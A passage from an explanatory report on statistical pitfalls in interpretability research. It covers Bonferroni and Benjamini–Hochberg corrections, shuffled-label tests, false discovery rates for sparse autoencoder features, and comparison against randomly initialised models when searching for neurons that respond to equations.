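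*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when comparing groups of neurons with random groups, and notes that the procedure assumes that the tests are independent. Neurons in the same model are often not independent. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) compares the search for concept directions to the search for genes that cause a disease, where corrections for multiple testing are routine.

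### Searches that used these checks

None of the statistical studies here searched for mathematical neurons in a code model, but they show how much a proper check can change the result. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) examined concept directions in image models and found that an earlier method's t-test had a false-positive rate of 100 per cent on the concepts tested, because the test underestimated how much results vary when the labels are random. Shuffling the labels and applying a Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to zero.

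*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for units that respond to medical diagnoses in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For four prediction tasks, it scored all 2,304 coordinates of the model's internal states (not feed-forward neurons) by how strongly and how exclusively each one tracks a diagnosis. After a Bonferroni correction, the best pair of coordinate and diagnosis was significant in only two of the four tasks. In one of the other two, the coordinate in the best pair had the strongest link with transport accidents of any coordinate in the model.

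That failure is partly due to the test. It measured strength by rank, so the lowest possible p-value was 1 in 2,304. The correction multiplied this by more than 2,304, so no coordinate could pass on strength alone. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that exclusiveness effectively decided the outcome, and that their formulas assume diagnoses are independent, though related ones aren't.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) used shuffled labels instead of those formulas and compared each score with the best score from every shuffle. It kept each patient's diagnoses together when shuffling, which preserved the relationships between diagnoses. In a newer version of TabPFN, less than 1 per cent of the coordinates passed this test.

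Dictionaries make the searches even larger. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gave each dictionary feature an artificial copy that correlates with the other features in the same way but has no connection of its own with the labels. A feature passed if it predicted the labels better than its copy by a large enough margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, 129 of 512 features in Pythia-70M passed as signals of positive or negative sentiment, so we might expect up to about 13 of those 129 to be false.

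Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent carry no relevant signal, but a feature can fail because the test was too weak to detect its signal. The 512 features tested were also the most active of 32,768. Selecting features this way is a poor start to a search for equations, since a feature that activates only on a rare concept would probably never be tested.

### The same search in an untrained model

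Some misleading results remain after all these corrections. The token `=` has a different input vector from other tokens even before training, so some neurons with random weights will respond to it more than to most tokens. Their link with equations is real, so it will hold up on new text and be stronger than any link found with shuffled labels, but it doesn't reflect anything the model has learned.

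*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. If the best neuron scores 0.60 in the trained model and 0.55 in the random copy, most of that score probably comes from the tokens themselves. If the random copy reaches only 0.20, the model is much more likely to have learned the neuron's response to equations.
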